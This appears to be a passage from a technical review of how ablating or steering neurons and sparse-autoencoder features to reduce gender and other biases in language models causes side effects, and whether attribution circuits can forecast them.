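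Suppressing bias-related neurons can also damage grammar. Veloso and Schütze removed only five neurons from Olmo and looked at the ten most likely next tokens on prompts that call for a pronoun. Among those tokens, personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

### Why a bias test would count this as success

A test with only stereotype prompts would show apparent progress, because "she" had become less likely after "nurse" and the gap between masculine and feminine answers had narrowed. It wouldn't show that "she" had also become less likely in prompts about women or sisters.

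Even a test that checks the quality of the language can miss this. StereoSet, a common benchmark, offers a stereotyped continuation, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, describe how its overall score combines two measures:

$$\mathrm{ICAT} = \mathrm{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\, 100 - \mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

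LMS is the percentage of examples in which the model ranks at least one of the two meaningful continuations above the unrelated one. SS is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. A model could lose the ability to connect any word with a gender, even "woman" with "she", and still write sensible sentences. It could then have an LMS of 100 and, on the gender examples, an SS of 50, which would give it a perfect score of 100.

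On 104 gender examples from StereoSet, ablating the 50 neurons in Llama lowered the average probability of the stereotyped continuation from 65.3% to 62.6% and raised that of the anti-stereotyped one from 26.3% to 27.6%. Both changes would count as improvements on StereoSet, but neither was statistically significant. The factual loss appeared only in tests that include factual gender.

### Other language tasks

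The damage can extend to abilities unrelated to gender. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied edges between model components using sentences about nationality, such as "Afghan people are so", and professions, such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". To reduce bias, they replaced the signals on the most important edges with signals from an altered prompt, such as one about Emirati people, for whom they had found no bias.

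They changed 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2. They also measured performance on two unrelated tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable and finding names of people, places and organisations in a text. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Sentence type | Change in bias | Grammar task | Names task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | "Afghan people are so" | −35.9 | −22.6 | −20.4 |
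| GPT-2 Large | "Afghan people are so" | +8.9 | −3.1 | −6.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −71.3 | −4.7 | −3.4 |
| Llama-2 | "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −35.4 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Llama-2 | "The doctor did a mistake…" | −28.8 | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | "The doctor did a miracle…" | −1.2 | −10.0 | −1.2 |

The side effects were not proportional to the reduction in bias. In one case, Llama-2's measured bias fell by a third with almost no side effects, while in another, GPT-2 Large lost a tenth of its grammar performance with almost no reduction in bias. In GPT-2 Large, adding "As expected" to the sentence changed the result from an increase in bias to the largest reduction in the study.

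Chandna and colleagues attribute the losses to edges that contribute to both bias and general language ability. That is plausible, but they do not report replacing the same number of randomly chosen edges, so we can't tell whether changing any 400 edges in GPT-2 Small would have done similar harm. The important edges also changed when they fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, so edges that are safe to change may not remain safe after further training.

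### From one bias to another

Removing a gender bias can also affect how a model treats age, religion or disability. Chand and colleagues tested four ways of reducing bias in ten models. Two of them use a steering vector, a direction computed from the model's activations without a dictionary. The researchers took pairs of phrases such as "He is" and "She is", computed the difference between their activations, and extracted the main direction **v** in which the pairs differ. They then removed it from each activation **h**:

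$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

One version intervenes in the second-to-last layer and the other in the last five layers. Of the remaining two methods, one edits the model's weights and the other adds an instruction to the prompt. Targeting one bias sometimes reduced it, but frequently increased other biases or made the model less coherent.

The phrases "He is" and "She is" differ in factual gender, so removing the direction between them would probably weaken factual gender associations as well as stereotypes. StereoSet, which Chand and colleagues used, does not test for this.

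Training can have the same kind of side effect as editing neurons or features. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to eliminate gender bias, then tested them for bias on nine attributes. Average scores improved, but when the text did not contain enough information to answer the question, bias became significantly worse for some attributes, particularly physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

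A steering vector may also behave differently after a model is trained further. Raedler, Li and colleagues compared pretrained and fine-tuned models in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper. In pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the difference did not show in aggregate scores. They suggest that fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, so a vector for one behaviour overlaps with others. This matters because the models people normally use have been fine-tuned.

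### Which cause is responsible?

*GKnow* comes closest of these studies to separating the three causes, because Veloso and Schütze repeated the ablation in Llama in several ways. The table shows the change in the probability of the expected answer, in percentage points.

| What they changed in Llama | Stereotypes | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 neurons set to zero | −20.6 | −11.6 |
| Top 10 neurons set to zero | −4.1 | −1.4 |
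| Top 50 neurons set to their averages | −6.1 | −3.3 |
| 50 random neurons set to zero | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 50 neurons found only for stereotypes, set to zero | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The test with random neurons shows that zeroing 50 neurons does not by itself damage the model's knowledge of gender. The factual loss in Llama is also unlikely to come from intervening too strongly. Setting the same neurons to their averages, a gentler intervention, did less harm but also removed less of the stereotype. With either method, the model lost a little over half a point on facts for every point it lost on stereotypes. If strength were the main problem, we would expect the gentler method to lose less on facts for each point lost on stereotypes.

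The results for Olmo were less reassuring and depended heavily on how many neurons were suppressed. Setting its top 10 neurons to their averages lowered the expected answer by 5.1 points on stereotypes and 3.2 on facts. With 50 neurons, the losses were 13.9 points on stereotypes and 32.5 on facts, so the larger intervention reduced factual answers more than twice as much as the stereotypes it targeted.

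Removing the neurons found only for stereotypes hardly changed either stereotypes or facts. If the model had a separate mechanism for stereotypes, removing these neurons should have weakened stereotypes and left facts alone, so the result suggests that the neurons with the largest effects contribute to both. But neurons that appear on only one list may also rank lower on it, and they could have had little effect because they are weak.

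This still doesn't show whether the model uses one computation for both gender stereotypes and facts about gender. They could be separate directions that pass through the same neurons, in which case a dictionary might separate them even though neuron ablation can't. Evidence for shared directions comes from other behaviours. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* found that behaviours such as refusing requests and flattering the user share internal representations, and that changing one altered others, though the effects were not symmetric.

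Repeating the *GKnow* test with features would help, provided that the feature and neuron interventions were equally strong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that it is difficult to decide what counts as equal. They kept the model, the dictionary and a group of features fixed, but computed the features' strengths in two ways, with the SAE's encoder and by fitting the strengths directly to the activation. When they patched the features from one sentence into another, the two methods changed the activation slightly differently.

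They then rescaled the second change to match the first, either in length or in how much it altered the next-token probabilities overall. On 304 inputs that test whether Llama-3.1-8B prefers "is" or "are", the two changes still differed in their effect on the answer by an average of 0.181 logits when matched by length, but by only 0.021 when matched by output. The first change reversed the model's preference in 175 cases. The second reproduced all of these reversals when matched by output, and all but 11 when matched by length.

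Matching by output doesn't always give the smallest difference. On 24 inputs that test "himself" against "herself" in Gemma-2-2B, matching the length separately at each token position gave the smallest, 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for matching by output. A study that compares the damage from ablating 50 features and 50 neurons could therefore reach different conclusions depending on how it matches the two. Zhang and colleagues measured only the intended effect, so their results don't show which matching method would compare side effects most fairly.

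## Can a circuit show the side effects of removing a feature in advance?

Researchers found the side effects described so far only because they tested for them. A circuit might show side effects before anyone removes a feature. If a feature that contributes to a stereotype also feeds a feature for pronouns, a researcher who finds both links in the unmodified model can protect its handling of pronouns, or at least test it.

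### From links to a forecast

One way to make such a forecast has four steps:

1. List the features that the target feature influences directly. The list should come from an unpruned graph, since pruning keeps only what matters for one answer.
2. Estimate the effect through each link. This is the target's strength, times the slope of the downstream feature with respect to it, times the slope of an output score with respect to the downstream feature.
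3. Mark the links that serve behaviour the model should keep.
4. Ablate the feature if those links are weak. If they are strong, cut only the harmful links.

In this example with invented numbers, the prompt begins "My sister is a nurse". A gender feature has a strength of 3.0 and feeds two other features. One promotes a stereotype about nurses, measured by a "nurse" score, and the other promotes the correct pronoun, measured by a "she" score.

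| | Nurse-stereotype feature | Pronoun feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Slope with respect to the gender feature | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Slope of the score with respect to this feature | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Predicted fall in score if the gender feature is removed | 3.0 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.2 | 3.0 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.7 |

Removing the gender feature should therefore lower the "she" score more than twice as much as the "nurse" score. Cutting only its link to the nurse-stereotype feature should still lower the "nurse" score by 1.2 but leave the "she" score unchanged.

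### Cutting one link

*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) provides a framework for intervening on chosen paths through a network instead of whole nodes. In the example, a researcher would compute the nurse-stereotype feature with the gender feature absent, and everything else with it present. The nurse-stereotype feature would fall from 2.0 to 0.8, and the pronoun feature would stay at 1.0.

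An ordinary language model has no separate connection between two learned features, because all later layers read the same residual stream. To cut the link from the gender feature to the nurse-stereotype feature, the researcher has to calculate how much the first contributes to the second on each token, then lower the second by that amount. This can have its own side effects. If the nurse-stereotype feature raises the pronoun feature by 0.1 per unit, lowering the nurse-stereotype feature by 1.2 also lowers the pronoun feature by 0.12, which lowers the "she" score by 0.18.

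Few experiments have cut links this precisely. Kamath and colleagues came close when they changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features only where certain attention heads computed their keys, which left those features unchanged for the rest of the model. Chandna and colleagues tried to reduce bias by changing hundreds of links between whole model components at once, so their mixed results don't show how well cutting a single link between features would work.

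### Where the arithmetic fails

The forecast for the pronoun feature is wrong. Removing the gender feature lowers the pronoun feature's input by 3.0 × 0.6 = 1.8, but the pronoun feature's strength is only 1.0 and cannot fall below zero. The "she" score therefore falls by 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5, not 2.7.

A researcher can easily correct this error by capping the predicted fall at the feature's strength, which the graph includes. Inactive features are harder to handle. Suppose the gender feature also inhibits a feature that promotes "they". That feature's input is −0.9, so it is inactive, and each unit of the gender feature lowers the input by 0.5. Removing the gender feature raises the input by 1.5, to 0.6, so the "they" feature becomes active and the model becomes more likely to write "they". A forecast based on slopes misses this change, because the "they" feature's slope is zero while it is inactive,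 and an attribution graph normally has no nodes for inactive features.

Larger interventions make such errors more likely. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes the gradient estimate as decent for small pieces of the activation, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. A single feature is a small piece, but SHIFT removed 55 features together. If two of those features each contribute 0.8 to a third feature whose strength is 1.0, removing either one lowers it by 0.8, but removing both lowers it by only 1.0, to zero, instead of by 1.6.

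Running the model without a feature shows exactly how removing it changes the output on a given prompt, so a forecast is unnecessary there. Forecasting from a circuit would be more useful for screening thousands of candidate features, or for finding behaviours that nobody had thought to test.

### Features that detect and features that drive

Side effects should be easiest to predict for a feature that acts directly on the output. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly detect something in the text, from output features, which mainly influence what the model writes. They score every feature on each role, based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most.

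The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among those 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens then ranks highest in the model's predictions. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p*, and the vocabulary has |*V*| tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

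The "primary" feature from the first section has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. A feature rarely scores high on both.

The output score predicts whether steering with a feature will work, and computing it takes only one run of the model per feature. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with a score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of intended tokens in a short generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen features brought no significant improvement.

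Arad and colleagues also tested the filter on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and reported a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's own SAE results. Not all of this came from the filter:

| Method, on instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
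| The same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Compared with their own unfiltered results, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

A high output score means that a feature promotes the tokens its direction suggests, but the score does not measure the feature's other effects. A detecting feature produces even its main effect through other features, so its direction is a poor guide to what removing it would change. A circuit would therefore add the most information for detecting features.

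### Learning the effects of steering from generated text

Researchers can also measure which features change when they steer a model, without tracing how the change happens. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) added a feature's direction to the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and had the model write 896 short texts. They ran those texts back through the model and recorded the strength of each SAE feature. To get a list of effects, they subtracted each feature's average strength in texts written without steering from its average in the steered texts.

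One feature is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it mainly strengthened features for the digits of years, presumably because a year often comes next in a date. It did not make the model write about months. Someone relying on the feature's label would miss this kind of effect.

Chalnev and colleagues then used these measurements to design better steering vectors, in a method they call SAE-Targeted Steering. They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear function that predicts the change in every feature, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$, from the vector **x**:

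$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{x}M + \mathbf{b}$$

Here **b** is the part of the change that does not depend on the vector's direction. To strengthen feature *j*, they take the matching column of *M* and subtract a term that counteracts those general changes:

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\|M\mathbf{b}\|}$$

This formula does not explicitly penalise changes in other features. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the training data does so indirectly. They had scaled each vector to raise the model's prediction loss by the same amount, so vectors that disturbed many features had to be weaker and had smaller recorded effects on any one of them.

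The test of SAE-Targeted Steering covered nine topics, such as weddings and London. The overall score was a score for staying on topic multiplied by a score for coherence. At the best strength for each topic, SAE-Targeted Steering averaged 0.36, compared with 0.13 for adding the feature's own direction and 0.22 for a vector computed from contrasting prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, its advantage over the contrasting-prompts vector was smaller, at 0.34 compared with 0.25, and the contrasting-prompts vector scored higher on four of the nine topics.

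Another test used the predictions for all features at once, by solving for a vector that would change the target and nothing else. This method averaged only 0.12 in Gemma-2-2B. Solving for the vector can magnify small errors in *M*, so the predictions may be good enough to choose a direction but not to cancel every side effect.

The measurements come from text that the model wrote, so they include effects that pass through attention or later tokens. But they cover steering, not removal, and they do not identify a link that someone could cut. The scores measure only topic and coherence, so a steering vector could score well and still increase a bias.

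### Forecasts compared with observed effects

Ameisen and colleagues' graphs predicted fairly well how much ablating one feature would affect others. A feature's total influence over all paths also predicted how much ablating it would change the model's output better than its direct edges to the output did, which supports following the links through several steps.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) made a larger comparison, with 36,000 interventions on graphs of conversations. Each intervention added a vector of length 1 along an upstream feature's direction at every token of one speaker's turn, and the paper measured how a downstream feature changed. The sign of the link between the two features correctly predicted the direction of the change in at least 95% of cases in every graph. Links with larger weights tended to have larger effects.

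These results are encouraging, but the test avoids the errors in the example above. It measured the downstream feature's input before the threshold, where a value can fall below zero. It also used only the 40 strongest links in each graph and added a fixed amount of a feature instead of removing the feature.

Removing a feature or connection can mean replacing its value with zero, with an average or with its value on another input, and the predicted size of the effect depends on which is used. *FlyHack* (2026) studied a model of fly vision whose wiring follows a map of the fly's brain, and compared attribution scores with the effect of cutting every connection, one at a time. The scores ranked the important connections highly under all three replacements, but the sizes of the predicted effects were meaningful only for the kind of replacement that the scores had assumed. In the nurse example,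 if the gender feature's average strength is 1.0, setting it to that average instead of zero lowers its strength by 2.0 rather than 3.0, and the "nurse" score falls by 0.8 rather than 1.2.

Two attribution methods also missed some of the most important connections when the replacement was an average. Inhibitory connections made up 44% of those missed by one method and 50% of those missed by the other. The network was small and did not process language, but with the same weakness in a language model, the methods would miss features that become active once a removed feature stops suppressing them.

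Duan predicted the side effects of steering features without using a circuit. Before steering, Duan computed simple statistics for 300 features in each of four models, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features and how strongly it points towards particular output tokens. Duan then steered each feature and counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than a set amount. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual counts ranged from 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B.

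Duan then used the forecasts to choose features that had not been used to fit the forecasts. In Llama, the features with the best forecasts changed about a quarter fewer later features, relative to their effect on the output, than those with the worst. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2 small and 4% in Gemma, and there was no reliable difference in Pythia-70M. The most useful statistic differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

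Such a forecast could help someone avoid removing a feature with many side effects, but it gives only the number of affected features, not what they concern, such as pronouns or punctuation.

### Compensation by later layers

When researchers ablate part of a model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, can make a forecast wrong even if every link from the removed feature to its immediate neighbours is right.

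Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later parts are not responding to damage, because their opposition already exists in the intact model. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their values on a statement to their values on its opposite, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer. (These units were neurons and other directions taken from the model's weights.) For 68 of the units, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

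$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

At λ = 1 the model runs normally, at λ = 0 the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and at λ = −1 they have the values for the opposite statement. For example, a unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.8 contributes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 in the normal run, which works against the right answer, and 0.5 when the signal is removed. The contribution rises only because the unit's opposition to the signal disappears along with the signal, though the rise can look like the unit is compensating for the loss. Of the 68 units, 52 had a negative γ.

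If compensation usually works this way, a circuit can include it as an ordinary inhibitory path. Suppose a third feature has a strength of 2.0. Each unit of the gender feature also raises this third feature by 0.5, and each unit of the third feature lowers the "nurse" score by 0.4. Removing the gender feature lowers the third feature by 1.5, which raises the "nurse" score by 0.6, so the score falls by 0.6 overall instead of 1.2. A graph that omits the third feature would predict twice the real reduction in the stereotype.

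The response was linear only while the neurons stayed between their values on the two statements, and it levelled off beyond that range. The later units were also not SAE features, which can stay at zero below a threshold and then suddenly become active. A neuron or direction that can take either sign may respond more smoothly. Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share with a negative γ may not apply to other units.

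*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that layers correct each other on nearly all tokens without any ablation, which supports the idea that opposition is part of normal processing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main circuit and then looks for parts that mattered little before but have become important. It reports that a circuit found in the intact model can stop explaining the model once the model is disturbed. A forecast would therefore need a second graph, computed after the removal, which loses some of the benefit of predicting in advance.

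### From one prompt to the next

A forecast from one attribution graph applies to one prompt, but a removed feature is missing on every prompt. Hoang and colleagues removed features in many different contexts. They had enough data on 10,632 features related to which country a city is in, taken from three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Only 25 of these changed the output logits in one consistent direction. Among 239 features active on tasks such as copying, rule-following and translation, only three did.

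The effects of 14–36% of the country features, depending on the SAE, varied across prompts but lay mostly within a few directions, so a forecast based on many prompts might describe them. But a feature can also support a task consistently while its removal affects different tokens in different prompts. In one task, the model had to find the label for certain words in the prompt. Removing nine features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. When the first nine were removed, the token that lost probability depended on the label in the prompt.

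Virtual weights don't depend on a single prompt, but they leave out a feature's effect on where the model attends, as do graphs with frozen attention patterns. In "The nurse thanked the mechanic because she", a gender feature on "nurse" could affect how strongly "she" attends to that word, and so who the model takes the sentence to be about.

### Has anyone forecast the side effects of debiasing?

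Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, came close to answering this question. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of names or professions and asked it to label each with a race, gender or education level. They ranked SAE features either by attribution or by how strongly each feature correlates with a group. They then ablated up to 100 features per layer and measured bias and the model's ability to recognise the race or gender associated with a name.

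| Features removed | Intended change | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of names, by attribution | gender bias about professions −6.1% | name accuracy +0.8% |
| Race of names, by attribution | race bias about professions −34.2% | name accuracy −2.1% |
| Education, by attribution | education bias +75.5% | gender bias −9.7%, race bias −9.4% |
| Education, by correlation | education bias −31% | gender bias −4%, race bias +3% |

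The first two rows show that removing features can reduce a bias with little harm to a related ability. The third row shows a failure that the attribution scores did not reveal. With the features in that row removed, the model tended to answer "Bachelor's" whatever the profession, which moved its answers further from US employment statistics.

The scores estimated how much each feature affected the probability of the model's original answer, but not which answer would replace it. Computing the effect on the probability of each of the five education levels might have indicated the replacement in advance. This would have required a few more backward passes, and the estimate could still have failed for the reasons above.

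Shan and Mueller measured all these side effects after the ablation. No study appears to have used a feature circuit to predict the side effects of reducing a bias and then checked the prediction. No study appears to have compared removing a bias-related feature with cutting only its harmful links, either.
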